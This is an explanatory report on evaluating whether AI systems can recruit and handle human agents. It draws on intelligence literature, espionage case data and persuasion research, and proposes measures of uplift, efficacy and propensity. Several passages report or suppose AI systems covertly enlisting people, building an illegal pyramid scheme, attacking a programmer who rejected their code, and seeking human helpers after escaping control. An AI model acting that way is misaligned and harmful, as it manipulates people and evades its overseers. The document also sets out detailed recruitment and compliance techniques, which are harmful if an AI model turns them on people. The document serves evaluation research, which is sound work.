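# Evaluating AI capability to recruit and handle human agents

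## What recruiting and handling a person involves

Recruiting a human agent means finding a person who has access to something and persuading them to pass it on, or act on it, in secret. Handling means keeping the arrangement going afterwards. Intelligence services have long trained officers to do both, and some of what they learned is public, in declassified syllabuses, memoirs and articles in the CIA's journal. A language model can keep up a conversation for months and write in almost any voice, so it might be able to do some or all of a recruiter's work. Testing for that ability requires a fairly exact description of the work, and the fullest descriptions are in the intelligence literature.

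### Who is who

A *human agent* is a person who has agreed to act secretly, or against their duties, for someone else. A *case officer*, or handler, is the intelligence officer who recruits and directs human agents, and a *target* is a person the officer is trying to recruit. *Tasking* is giving a human agent a specific thing to do or find out. *Handling* is the wider job of keeping that person willing, productive, honest and undetected. Human agents are not staff. *Covert Human Intelligence Sources*, a page by the British security service MI5 for people who might take on the role, describes volunteers who fit the work around jobs and families, some for a very short time and others for years.

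The word "agent" is ambiguous. MI5's *How Spies Operate* uses it for a secret source and warns that Americans often use it for an employee of the FBI or CIA. The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, used it for both officers and recruits. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, avoids this confusion by using it only for the recruit.

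Computer scientists use the word "agent" in yet another sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the two meanings share a root, since an agent acts on someone else's behalf, whether it is a landlord's estate agent or a program that books a train ticket. To avoid ambiguity, *human agent* below always means a person, and *AI system* means the model under test together with its memory and tools.

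### The six steps

Burkett describes a recruitment cycle of six steps: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and either transferring the human agent to another officer or ending the relationship. The CIA's job notice for case officers uses the verbs for the first five steps to describe the job. An invented, low-stakes case about a chess trophy shows how each step depends on the one before.

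Eastgate chess club will play Westgate for the county title in May. Eastgate's captain wants to know which openings Westgate is preparing and asks a member, Nora, to find out.

*Spotting* starts from the captain's question. Nora works out who at Westgate would see the preparation notes and identifies Tom, the club secretary. Burkett describes the same order, in which analysts or policymakers state a need and the officer looks for someone who can meet it. Spotting has to produce a name and some reason to believe that the person has access.

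Nora may be wrong about Tom. In the *assessing* step, she checks whether he really sees the notes and begins on harder questions, such as what he wants and whether he could live with a secret. (Case officers traditionally sort motives into money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego, abbreviated as MICE.) Tom does have access to the shared folder, and Westgate's captain has kept him out of the first team for three seasons. The step ends when Nora either judges that he is worth more of her time or drops him.

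The next step is *developing*, which can take far longer than the steps before it. Nora and Tom get talking at tournaments and later meet for coffee. She keeps assessing him, and she asks for Westgate's practice timetable, which is not public but hardly matters, to learn whether he will respond to a request. Burkett makes this test part of the step, but he focuses on how six principles of influence, which he abbreviates to RASCLS, work in exchanges like these. Before going further, Nora needs Tom to want the meetings himself and to have done her at least one small favour. The KGB seems to have taught similar patience. According to ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026), KGB officers were to find a person with useful access or future potential, get to know them, and watch and gather background well before making any open pitch.

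*Recruiting* is the step in which Nora asks Tom to pass her the notes every week until the final and to tell nobody, and he agrees. They must both understand the agreement in the same way. If Tom thinks he has promised only one look at one file, he has agreed to do Nora a favour but not to become her agent.

In *handling*, Nora asks which defence Westgate's strongest player is working on, Tom reports back, and she checks his answer against what Westgate plays in its next match. To judge how much influence an officer has, Burkett asks whether the agent discloses where his own information comes from, puts subjects off limits, admits when he does not know something, and takes reasonable risks to find out. Burkett also asks whether the agent hands over things that would get him into trouble, and how closely he follows directions about collecting information and travelling to meetings. Nearly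 all of this is observable behaviour, so an evaluator could score it. Because handling has no finished product, it succeeds only as long as Tom keeps providing sound notes, remains willing, and is not suspected by anyone at Westgate.

Nora moves away in March. If Raj takes over, the *transfer* has worked when Tom does for Raj what he did for Nora. If Eastgate decides to stop, the *ending* has worked when Tom stops too and the secret does not get out.

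Real cases don't always follow this sequence. Assessment never fully ends, and some people skip the early steps. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that many of the most valuable human agents walked in and volunteered. The sequence is still useful for testing. Mulligan distinguishes persuading a target to meet, persuading a developed contact to become an agent, and persuading an agent to continue, and an AI system might be good at the first and very bad at the last. An evaluator can record a *stage conversion rate*, the share of people at one stage who go on to the next. For people who agree to become agents, the evaluator can also record *retention*, the share still carrying out tasks after a given time. Such a test would use *stand-in targets*, meaning volunteers, role-players or simulated people, in place of real targets.

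### What recruitment is not

Five features distinguish recruitment from activities that are easily confused with it. The recruiter picks out a particular person, who acts repeatedly, runs a personal risk, keeps the activity secret, and stays in a relationship with whoever sets the tasks. For spies the risk is extreme. Burkett mentions death and long imprisonment, and notes that even an exposed spy who escapes prison will almost certainly lose their job and reputation, and possibly their family and friends. Tom risks losing his friends at the club. The features are a matter of degree. For example, MI5's briefest helpers barely have a continuing relationship.

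| Activity | Chosen person | Repeated acts | Personal risk | Secrecy | Continuing relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the person knows there is one | Yes | Yes |
| Changing an opinion in one conversation | Rarely | No | Little or none | No | No |
| Open hiring for a lawful job | Sometimes | Sometimes | Ordinary risks of work | No | Sometimes |
| Fraud that ends with one payment | Sometimes | No | Loss of money, which the victim does not foresee | Often | No |
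| Tricking an unwitting helper | Sometimes | Sometimes | Possible, but hidden from the helper | On the deceiver's side | Sometimes |

Experiments on AI persuasion mostly belong in the table's second row. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants from crowd-working platforms. Participants who talked to the model rated a belief from 0 to 100, chatted for at least five turns, rated it again, and then faced choices about acting on it, one of which involved money. The shifts in ratings and choices are real effects, but the participants had signed up for a study, stood to lose very little and had no further dealings with the model. Tom could be convinced by one conversation that Westgate's captain is a fool and still refuse to open the folder.

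Open hiring needs even less of the recruiter's skill, because workers come forward. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI systems can post paid tasks for people. The median price was $25 per worker, and the median listing drew 29 applications. About a third of the listings arrived through software interfaces, which does not prove that an AI system wrote them. Some listings sought help with account fraud or impersonation. Such a market can therefore replace a recruiter for some illicit tasks, at least those a stranger will do for a small fee, but it is a poor way to reach a specific person, such as the only one who can open a particular folder.

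A fraudster's story only has to last until the victim pays. Mulligan gives the example of scammers who imitate a relative's voice pleading for a ransom. A case officer's story has to hold up for months, against someone with time to think and check. Burkett's retelling of the Aldrich Ames case shows how a single sale can turn into recruitment. Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985, meaning to sell information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin of the KGB paid him, made no threats, and talked about keeping him safe. Ames wrote out a list of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union and kept spying until his arrest in 1994.

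In criminal law, an unwitting helper is called an "innocent agent". Krook illustrates the term with an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of the murder. An AI system could likewise break a plan into errands that each look harmless. This takes planning and concealment, but the system doesn't have to persuade the helper to accept a risk, because the helper sees none. It is harder to classify helpers who suspect something and prefer not to ask, which Krook thinks may count as guilty knowledge. Human agents, unlike unwitting helpers, have to know that they are acting in secret or against their duties, but they can be quite wrong about whom they serve and might not realise that their case officer is software.

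### Three cases, and what to measure in each

An AI system could advise a human officer on recruitment, recruit people for a state or criminal group, or recruit people for its own purposes. An evaluation result for one of these roles can be nearly useless for judging another.

In the first role, the AI system advises a human recruiter. Mulligan imagines a case officer who gives a model a contact's social media posts, operational cables and political background before a meeting, and gets advice on what language to use, which topics to avoid and which objections to expect. The relevant measure is *uplift*, which is how much better a human recruiter does with the AI system than without it. Measuring uplift requires a comparison, ideally one that randomly assigns recruiters to work with or without the system.

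Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that a RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from AI access, that the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions. The guidelines also note that "uplift" presumes an improvement, while a trial may find no effect or a negative one. A negative effect seems possible here, since fluent but shallow advice could make a good officer worse. A trial also shouldn't treat one recruiter's results as independent of each other. Twenty recruiters with ten stand-in targets each supply much less evidence than two hundred independent recruiters would, because each recruiter's ten results depend on the same person's talents. Members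 of the group without the system may also quietly use a chatbot of their own, a form of contamination that the guidelines list among the threats to a valid result.

When a state or criminal group uses the AI system as a recruiter, the evaluator should mainly measure *efficacy*, meaning how far the system's attempts change what people believe or do, against some baseline. The group supplies the intent, so the evaluator should tell the system to recruit and see how far it gets. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, envisages a system that runs dozens or hundreds of recruitments in parallel with minimal human input. At that scale, even a low success rate can still produce many human agents. To use invented figures, an officer might recruit two of ten targets, while an AI system that recruits one in a hundred would have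 five agents after 500 approaches. Any of the 495 people who did not agree might report the system, so the score also has to include exposure.

SCSP is less helpful for estimating the true rate. It claims that no algorithm can build the trust needed to make someone betray their country, but a few pages later it describes an AI system that chats with a contact for months until trust is established. These claims can't both be right, and both rest on workshops and published sources rather than a trial.

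In some arrangements, the AI system's role falls between adviser and recruiter. In SCSP's fictional scenario, the AI system starts a conversation with a foreign researcher and continues it for about a week, and a human officer takes over once the researcher offers a secure means of contact. SCSP wants an accountable human to have the final judgement on recruitment and tasking. A test of this arrangement would need to measure the AI system's efficacy before the handover and the uplift it gives the human officer afterwards.

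Finally, an AI system might enlist people for ends of its own. In Krook's example, a user tells a system to make lots of money and comes back to find that it has hired people and built an illegal pyramid scheme. The user supplied the goal, but nobody had approved the means the system chose. A system might also pursue a goal that nobody had given it. The most extreme case is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Such a system could well seek human help. There is little marketplace evidence for anything like this. Mehta and Deshkumar saw a coding assistant's account posting small jobs, apparently unaided, but could not rule out that a person was behind it. Krook cites a more striking incident, in which an AI system published an attack on a programmer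 who had rejected its code.

The first thing to measure is *propensity*, which is how often an AI system attempts manipulation, whether or not it works. Telling the system to recruit would invalidate the measurement. Akbulut and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing a model told to use manipulative techniques with one given only a hidden goal. But even the second model was told to bring the participant round to a view. To learn whether a system would enlist someone unasked, an evaluator would have to give it an ordinary task that a human accomplice would make easier, and count how often it looks for one.

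Multiplying propensity by efficacy gives the share of tasks that end with a recruited person. If a system attempted recruitment in one task out of a thousand and one attempt in ten succeeded (invented figures again), that share would be one in ten thousand. Evaluators have to measure the two separately, since Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A low propensity is also little reassurance when a criminal group uses the system, because the group would ask it to recruit. The risk would then depend on whether the system refuses, and on how well it recruits if the group gets past the refusal.

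## Why people agree to spy

Tom, the club secretary, had a grudge against his captain and little to lose. A person who passes on military secrets can lose their life, so Burkett asks why anyone rational would agree. Even if nothing goes wrong, the spy has to keep up both an ordinary job and a secret one, sometimes for decades, and cannot openly enjoy the rewards without attracting suspicion.

Hating one's own government is less of an answer than it seems. If the government falls, everybody who wanted it gone benefits, including the people who stayed at home, so each of them has a reason to leave the spying to somebody else. This is the free-rider problem, and a rough inequality shows how severe it is. Suppose a person values the fall of the government at *B*, and their own spying would raise the chance of it by *d*. They would also get some private reward *r*. Their chance of getting caught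 is *q*, and the cost of it to them is *c*. On this simple accounting they should agree only if

*d* × *B* + *r* > *q* × *c*

For nearly everyone *d* is tiny, so even a passionate wish for change adds little to the left-hand side, and the private reward has to make up most of it. Burkett thinks this is the real reason CIA case officers learn to put the benefits first in a recruitment pitch, although he doubts that more than a handful of them could explain it. He thinks the OSS may have had an easier time recruiting in occupied countries during the Second World War. As the war turned against the Axis, people there came under pressure to show they had played some part in the resistance, which gave them a private reason to act.

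### The four traditional motives

MICE (money, ideology, compromise, ego) is mostly a list of private rewards, except for compromise, which works by making refusal harmful to the person. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) says the list seems to have first appeared in print in a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. It also notes that the list was based on common sense rather than research.

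John Walker is the standard case of spying for money. He was a US Navy radioman who worked with codes, and he became a millionaire by selling secrets to the Soviet Union for about 20 years. *Why Spy?* (Wilder, 2017) quotes a prison interview in which Walker says that "money solves everything" and blames the Soviets for his capture because they cut off the money he had used to keep his ex-wife quiet.

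Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years. Her motive was ideological, and she took no pay beyond her government salary. At her sentencing she said that she had felt morally obliged to help the island defend itself. This sense of obligation mattered because sympathy alone would have left her free to hope that someone else would help.

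Compromise, or coercion, is rare in recorded American cases, though common in films. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, finds that it was the sole or main motive for five of 209 people, and that all five began spying before 1980. The usual threats at that time were to harm relatives in communist Eastern Europe or to reveal that someone was gay. Both threats became much weaker once communism collapsed there and Americans became more accepting of homosexuality. CIA training also discourages coercion, because people who spy under threat tend to do as little as they can.

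Ego covers the wish for excitement, recognition or revenge. Harold Nicholson, a CIA case officer, began spying after the arrest of his colleague Aldrich Ames and thought he could avoid getting caught better than Ames had.

Burkett criticizes MICE for teaching case officers to look for weaknesses. An officer who thinks of agents as greedy or compromised will try to control them, and may come to treat them as flawed people who need punishing. He may also misread them. If an agent believes in the cause and also needs money, an officer who sees money as his only motive can make him feel like hired help. Burkett quotes an earlier operations officer, Christopher Felix, who had repeatedly seen Americans cut off an agent's funds to enforce discipline and thought this often led to unreliable information.

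Charney and Irvin's more basic objection is that the categories are so broad that almost any behaviour can be made to fit. People can use both money and ideology to express or defend their opinion of themselves, so everything except coercion could go under ego. Walker's son Michael, who joined his father's spy ring, testified that he did it "for the money and to please my father". The first motive fits under money, but the second doesn't fit well under any of the MICE categories.

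### Popov and his case officer

Pyotr Popov, a lieutenant colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began selling secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953. By the usual account, he needed the money to support a wife and a mistress. But Burkett estimates that the CIA paid him only a few thousand dollars in total, and he spent it carefully. He spied for about five years before the Soviets caught and executed him. They probably caught him because the British spy George Blake had betrayed him.

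That is very little money for the risk, and Burkett thinks the rest of the explanation is Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter. Kisevalter reminded Popov of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. He helped Popov look like a competent intelligence officer to his Soviet superiors. He also encouraged Popov's belief that the Soviet state had betrayed the Russian peasants and that only the United States was strong enough to help them. Another case officer offering the same money might not have given Popov these things.

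This single case is limited evidence, because Burkett is arguing for a rival framework, RASCLS, and wrote more than fifty years after the events. His labels for what Kisevalter did (liking, authority, reciprocation, commitment) would fit most good working relationships, so they are open to the same objection that Charney and Irvin make to MICE. The relationship probably made some difference, but the size of that difference is unknown because no one can observe how Popov's career would have gone with a less capable case officer.

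The case shows how an evaluator could go wrong. If a stand-in target's brief lists money as the only motive, an AI system will do well by offering a large enough sum, and it will get no credit for noticing the brother, the insecurity at work or the anger about the peasants. A more realistic brief would mix several motives and have the target mention only the most obvious one at first.

### What the American cases show

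Herbig's study is the fourth in a Defense Department series that began in 1992 with 117 people. It covers 209 Americans who began spying between 1947 and 2015. Most had been convicted, but some defected, died or received immunity before a trial. The researchers worked mainly from press reports, court papers and books. Coders used a detailed codebook to record each person's motives. When a person had several, the coders also judged which came first, a judgement Herbig calls subjective.

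The table shows how many people had each motive as their only or main one. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, and "ingratiation" means spying to please someone.

| Sole or main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
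| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The share of people motivated by money rose from 44 percent to 63 percent and then fell to 37 percent. Burkett quoted the 2008 edition's figures only up to 1989, and so described the rise but not the fall. Herbig connects the peak with a wave of young enlisted men in the 1980s who tried to sell secrets and usually failed. The later fall is harder to interpret, because prosecutors had begun bringing more cases over leaks to the press, unregistered work for foreign governments and illegal exports. Traditional espionage cases made up 95 percent of the 1980s group and 78 percent of the latest one. Some of the change in motives may therefore reflect a change in who gets prosecuted.

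The figures support Burkett on mixed motives. In the earliest group, 44 of the 68 people had a single motive, compared with 22 of the 67 in the latest. In the latest group, seven people spied for money alone, but money played some part for 37. Recognition was the main motive for one person in that group and a contributing motive for 18. An evaluator who built target profiles from main motives alone would almost entirely leave out recognition.

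Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, had a mixture of motives. He was thinking about retirement and hoped for a lucrative consulting job. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman secretly working for China, befriended him, paid for trips to Las Vegas and promised him a part in a new defence company. Kuo also told him that the information was going to Taiwan. Herbig ranks money first among Bergersen's motives, followed by a wish to please Kuo and a perhaps equally strong wish for recognition. Bergersen denied that money was the reason and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling. Either way, Kuo's offer would have meant much less to someone who was happy in his job and had ten years left in it.

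Most of the Americans in the study volunteered to spy. Volunteers made up 51 percent of the first group, 64 percent of the second and 59 percent of the third. Of the 207 people whose route is known, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Friends or relatives recruited 30 of the 87, and foreign intelligence services recruited the other 57, a little over a quarter of the 207.

So the six-step cycle describes how a minority of known American spies got started. Most decided to spy before any case officer could influence them. A good officer could still matter a great deal afterwards, as Kisevalter did, but an AI system that received such a volunteer should not get credit for creating the motive. A test should score the system's results with volunteers separately from its results with people it approaches.

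### Personality, crisis and opportunity

Many government employees want money or resent their bosses, but few of them spy, so motive alone cannot explain why some do. Wilder, a psychologist writing in the CIA's journal, argues that three things have to come together. The first is a personality with weaknesses such as thrill-seeking or a sense of entitlement, and too few healthy traits to balance them. The second is an acute personal crisis that makes spying look like a solution or the only way out. The third is opportunity, meaning access to secrets and to a customer who seems safe.

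Each element can make the others worse. An impulsive person is more likely to run up debts or lose a job, and the resulting stress weakens their judgement. Wilder says that some intelligence services also deliberately create crises in a target's life. Her account covers only self-interested spies, not people who spy because they think it is morally necessary, so it is a poor guide to someone like Montes, if Montes described her own motives accurately.

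Wilder draws on decades of case studies, including Project Slammer, in which US intelligence researchers interviewed and tested more than 40 imprisoned spies and spoke to people who had known them. This evidence is much more direct than the newspaper reports Herbig used, but the sample is small and limited to prisoners.

Herbig's data offer a partial check. About a third of the 209 people had reported trouble with debt before they began spying, and 19 had recently gone through a separation or divorce. The researchers could identify an immediate trigger, such as a financial emergency or a conflict at work, in at most 39 cases. That is fewer than one would expect if every spy needed a crisis. But much of the information is missing, and a private humiliation may never appear in a court file.

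In a companion article, *Why Spy Now?*, Wilder (2017) argues that life online strengthens all three elements. Anonymous groups can encourage grandiose or vengeful people, and someone with a gambling problem can reach an online casino at any hour. She thinks opportunity has changed most, because would-be spies can easily find customers and intelligence services can search for potential recruits much as advertisers search for customers. She also acknowledges that a person in crisis may meet someone online who talks them out of spying.

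The reasoning is plausible, but it comes largely from general research on online behaviour, such as surveys of internet trolls, and little in Herbig's data confirms it. Only six to eight people in the latest group, depending on which of her counts is used, made their first contact over the internet. But many of that group started spying before the internet was widely used, so the low number is weak evidence about the present.

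David Charney, a psychiatrist, puts more weight on wounded pride. In his view, people decide to spy because of an intolerable sense of personal failure, as they themselves define failure. Being passed over for promotion may hardly bother one officer but be unbearable to another. Spying brings relief at first because it feels like decisive action. Later the spy feels regretful, lonely, trapped and increasingly dependent on the handler. Charney divides a spy's career into ten stages and thinks the right incentives could persuade a spy to confess at some of them.

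Charney's account rests on three men, Earl Pitts, Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan, whom he interviewed as a member of their defence teams. Charney and Irvin argue that this made the spies less guarded. It could also have encouraged them to tell a sympathetic story, since it is easier to tell a psychiatrist that you felt like a failure than that you were greedy. The claim that spies come to feel trapped has better support. Project Slammer's 1990 interim report also found that the early excitement faded and the stress grew, while fear of punishment kept people from stopping. If that is typical, a spy may still be working after a year because leaving looks too dangerous, which would make *retention* a doubtful measure of willingness.

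### The people missing from the record

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people whom the authorities identified, and how the authorities find spies probably distorts it. Spies who suddenly have money to spend attract attention, as Ames did with his house and his Jaguar, which would make money look like a more common motive than it is. Volunteers may also be over-represented, because many first contact a foreign embassy, and Herbig notes that the FBI watches the embassies they are likely to approach. Someone whom a competent service recruits slowly and in private is more likely never to appear in the data.

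European research has the same limitation. Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, analysed court convictions from 2010 to 2021 and wrote that little was known about who was recruited or why, since most earlier work dealt with single cases. According to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, a newer study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency covers 70 convicted people, 47 of them linked to Russia. It combines public records with interviews of prosecutors and journalists, according to Nordic Defence Sector, and its researchers suspect there are many more cases. Evidence from 20 countries is useful, but it still covers only people who were convicted.

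Motives are also hard to establish afterwards. Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime because spies who have been caught tend to view their past intentions generously, but for some spies only the later explanation is available. Project Slammer found that spies rationalised their espionage even while they were committing it, and did not think of themselves as traitors.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Herbig reports debt trouble in a third of her cases, but this is weak evidence that debt matters unless we know how many people with the same jobs and access were also in debt. If a third of them were, debt made no difference. The ideal comparison for recruitment would be with people who were approached in a similar way and refused. Intelligence services presumably have files on many of them, but none of these studies includes such a group.

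Wilder's figures show why working backwards from spies to warning signs is so unreliable. US authorities arrested 20 spies across 1984 and 1985, which were exceptional years, and 1,220,678 top-secret clearances were active in 2015. Suppose that 20 of those clearance holders were spies, and that a screening test could identify 90 percent of spies while wrongly flagging only 5 percent of everybody else. These accuracy figures are invented, and generous. The test would flag 18 spies and about 61,000 innocent people.

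A recruiter who searched for the same warning signs would have a similar problem, since most troubled people would never agree to spy. It may be a smaller one, because some people who would never volunteer might say yes if asked, though nobody knows how many. An experiment with stand-in targets could at least record every refusal, which the historical studies cannot do.

### Whose circumstances the test measures

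Burkett and Wilder would probably expect different results from such an experiment. Burkett thinks a skilled officer can recruit beyond the usual pool of vulnerable people, so a better recruiter should do better with many kinds of target. Wilder's account implies that skill should matter most with the few people who already have the relevant weaknesses and are in a crisis. Charney and Irvin describe a compromise that Carson Eoyang proposed in 1994, in which the outcome depends on the combination of person and situation. Eoyang thought spies and heroic patriots might have similar characters.

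An evaluator could record each stand-in target's circumstances before the first contact, then randomly assign targets to human and AI recruiters. Separate results for each type of circumstance would show whether an AI system did better only with targets who had a grievance or needed money, which a single average would hide.

An average recruitment rate can be badly misleading. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, ten are in serious trouble and also have something worth stealing. System A recruits 30 percent of those ten and 0.1 percent of everyone else, while system B recruits 5 percent and 0.35 percent. Both recruit about four people, so their averages are nearly the same. But a hostile service that had already found the ten would get three agents with system A and probably none or one with system B.

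Most healthy volunteers in a study would not be vulnerable to recruitment as spies. They are unlikely to be facing bankruptcy or resentful about an old humiliation, and it would be wrong to put them in that position for a test. If 1 percent of volunteers were vulnerable, a study of 200 would include about two such people, which is far too few to distinguish a 30 percent success rate from a 5 percent one.

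## From first contact to agreement

Tom's grudge gives him a reason to help Nora, but she still has to get him from a first conversation to an agreement. Burkett thinks case officers should do this with six principles of influence: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment, liking and social proof (RASCLS). The psychologist Robert Cialdini described them in a 1984 book about how salespeople, fundraisers and con artists get people to say yes.

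### The six principles

*Reciprocation* means people feel obliged to return a favour. CIA trainers tell new case officers to always bring something to eat and drink. Burkett suggests starting a relationship with a small favour, such as help with a visa. The favour gives the officer a reason to get in touch again and makes it easier to ask for something in return.

*Liking* develops from shared interests, praise and attention. Burkett describes an officer who goes from associate to friend to confidant, until the target sees the officer as one of the few people who really understand him.

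*Authority* comes partly from the officer's cover story, which usually gives him an official position or makes him look successful in business. While developing a target, he may hint at other powers, such as hiring well-paid consultants. When he makes the pitch, he can suggest that the US government backs him.

*Social proof* is the habit of looking at what other people do when one is unsure. A recruiter has trouble using it, because talking about his current agents shows that he can't keep a secret. Instead, Burkett suggests mentioning spies whose cases are already public.

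*Scarcity* makes an offer more attractive because the offer may not last. The officer presents the pitch as a brief chance for the target to act on beliefs they have already expressed. Burkett thinks this urgency helps to overcome the free-rider problem. That claim seems too strong, because although a deadline makes it harder to put off a decision, the target can still let others take the risk just as easily.

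*Commitment* is the wish to stay consistent with what one has already said or done.

None of the six helps with spotting, which happens before the recruiter and the target have spoken. The table shows where Burkett thinks each one matters and what a test could record.

| Principle | Step of the cycle | What an evaluator could record |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | First contact and early developing | Whether targets who received a favour return it, compared with targets who received none |
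| Authority | Developing and recruiting | Whether the target asks for proof of who the recruiter is, and accepts the answer |
| Scarcity | Recruiting | How soon the target answers, and whether a yes still stands after the deadline |
| Commitment | Developing, leading into recruiting | The largest request the target has granted, and the reply to the next one |
| Liking | Assessing, developing and recruiting | How often the target starts a conversation or brings up something private |
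| Social proof | Recruiting, then handling | Whether hearing about other people's cooperation changes the target's answer |

All of these are things the target does, because counting how often an AI system uses each principle would not measure its efficacy.

### Starting with a small request

Burkett describes how an officer can recruit a foreign official through a series of small commitments. The two might begin by agreeing that their countries need informal ways to talk. Later the officer asks for something mundane but not public, classically an office telephone directory, and then for something more closely held. By the time of the pitch, the officer can describe spying as more of what they already do together. Burkett says this need not involve blackmail, since it appeals to the target's wish to be consistent. A target who has already handed over a directory might still see the pitch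 as a threat.

Psychologists call this technique "foot-in-the-door". In one of the classic experiments, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966, researchers telephoned housewives and asked whether several men could come into their homes and list all their household products. About 22 percent of women with no earlier contact agreed, compared with 53 percent of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days before. The researchers also tested whether earlier contact was enough by itself. Among women who had agreed to the soap interview but never had it, 33 percent agreed to the visit, as did 28 percent of those who had only heard about the organisation.

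In the other experiment, the large request was to put up a road-safety billboard in the front garden. Only 17 percent of homeowners agreed when they had received no earlier request. Of those who had earlier agreed to display a small road-safety sign, 76 percent said yes. Other groups had first received a small request that differed from the billboard request in subject, task, or both, and about 48 percent of each group agreed to the billboard. The two requests came two weeks apart and from different people, so rapport can't easily explain the result. Freedman and Fraser thought that people who had done a small favour came to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

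The groups in the billboard experiment had only 19 to 25 people each, and later studies found much smaller effects. Researchers often express these effects as a correlation, *r*, between getting the small request first and agreeing to the large one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis, reported an average *r* of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agree, this means that about 58 percent agree when the small request comes first and 42 percent when it doesn't. On the same scale, the 76 percent result is about 0.6 and the main household result is about 0.3.

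*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports direct replications in two countries. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either.

The explanation is also less settled than Burkett suggests. Burger (1999) reviewed the research in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* and concluded that several processes probably combine, including consistency, conformity and resistance to pressure. Burkett's example is American prisoners in the Korean War, whose captors got them to write mild criticisms of the United States and then expand on and defend them. Some believed for a time that they had committed war crimes. But these men could not leave, so they are a poor model for Tom.

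*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* tested a related idea, that people change their opinions to match what they have freely chosen to say. Researchers at 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write essays. Some argued against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse, and others did so with little choice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, attitudes changed whether or not people had acted by choice. So getting a target to put an opinion in writing may still change what the target thinks, but the usual explanation, that the change depends on free choice, looks doubtful.

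Two of Burkett's principles, reciprocation and commitment, may interfere with each other. According to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, a first act is supposed to commit someone only if they feel free to refuse and have no outside reason for doing it. If Nora buys Tom dinner and then asks for the practice timetable, he can tell himself he was returning a favour. He may feel grateful to her without seeing himself as somebody who helps Eastgate. An evaluator could test this by doing favours for only some of the targets who are asked for something small.

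### Starting with a large request

Cialdini and colleagues tried the opposite order in 1975, making a large request before a smaller one. Their assistants asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 17 percent of those who heard only this request agreed. They first asked other students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. After refusing that, 50 percent agreed to the zoo trip. When the assistants described both favours and let students choose either, 25 percent chose the trip, so hearing about the larger favour was not enough to produce the full effect. Cialdini attributed the effect to reciprocation, in which the person asking appears to have made a concession and the other person feels they should make one too.

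This "door-in-the-face" experiment had only 72 participants, but it has held up better than the billboard one. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated it with 410 people in Cologne and found almost the same pattern, as he explains in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat it.

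The door-in-the-face technique seems to affect what people agree to more than what they do. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis, gives an *r* of 0.13 for agreeing to a request, from 78 comparisons, and 0.05 for carrying it out, from 39 comparisons. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The University at Buffalo (2012), where the researchers worked, gave the example of people who agree to donate and then don't. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) has more data and puts the figures at 0.14 and 0.08, both statistically significant. The technique therefore probably does change what people do, but only a little over half as much as it changes what they say. A test that stopped at Tom's promise to send the notes would count him as a success even if he never sent them.

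Starting with the large request is also dangerous for a recruiter. If Nora begins by asking for Westgate's whole folder, she reveals what she wants, and Tom might tell his captain before she can ask for something smaller. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports that this order works only when the smaller request follows quickly, so she can't wait long between the two. Burkett would use this order once a relationship has developed, to make the first taskings seem less burdensome.

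### Costly, secret and illegal acts

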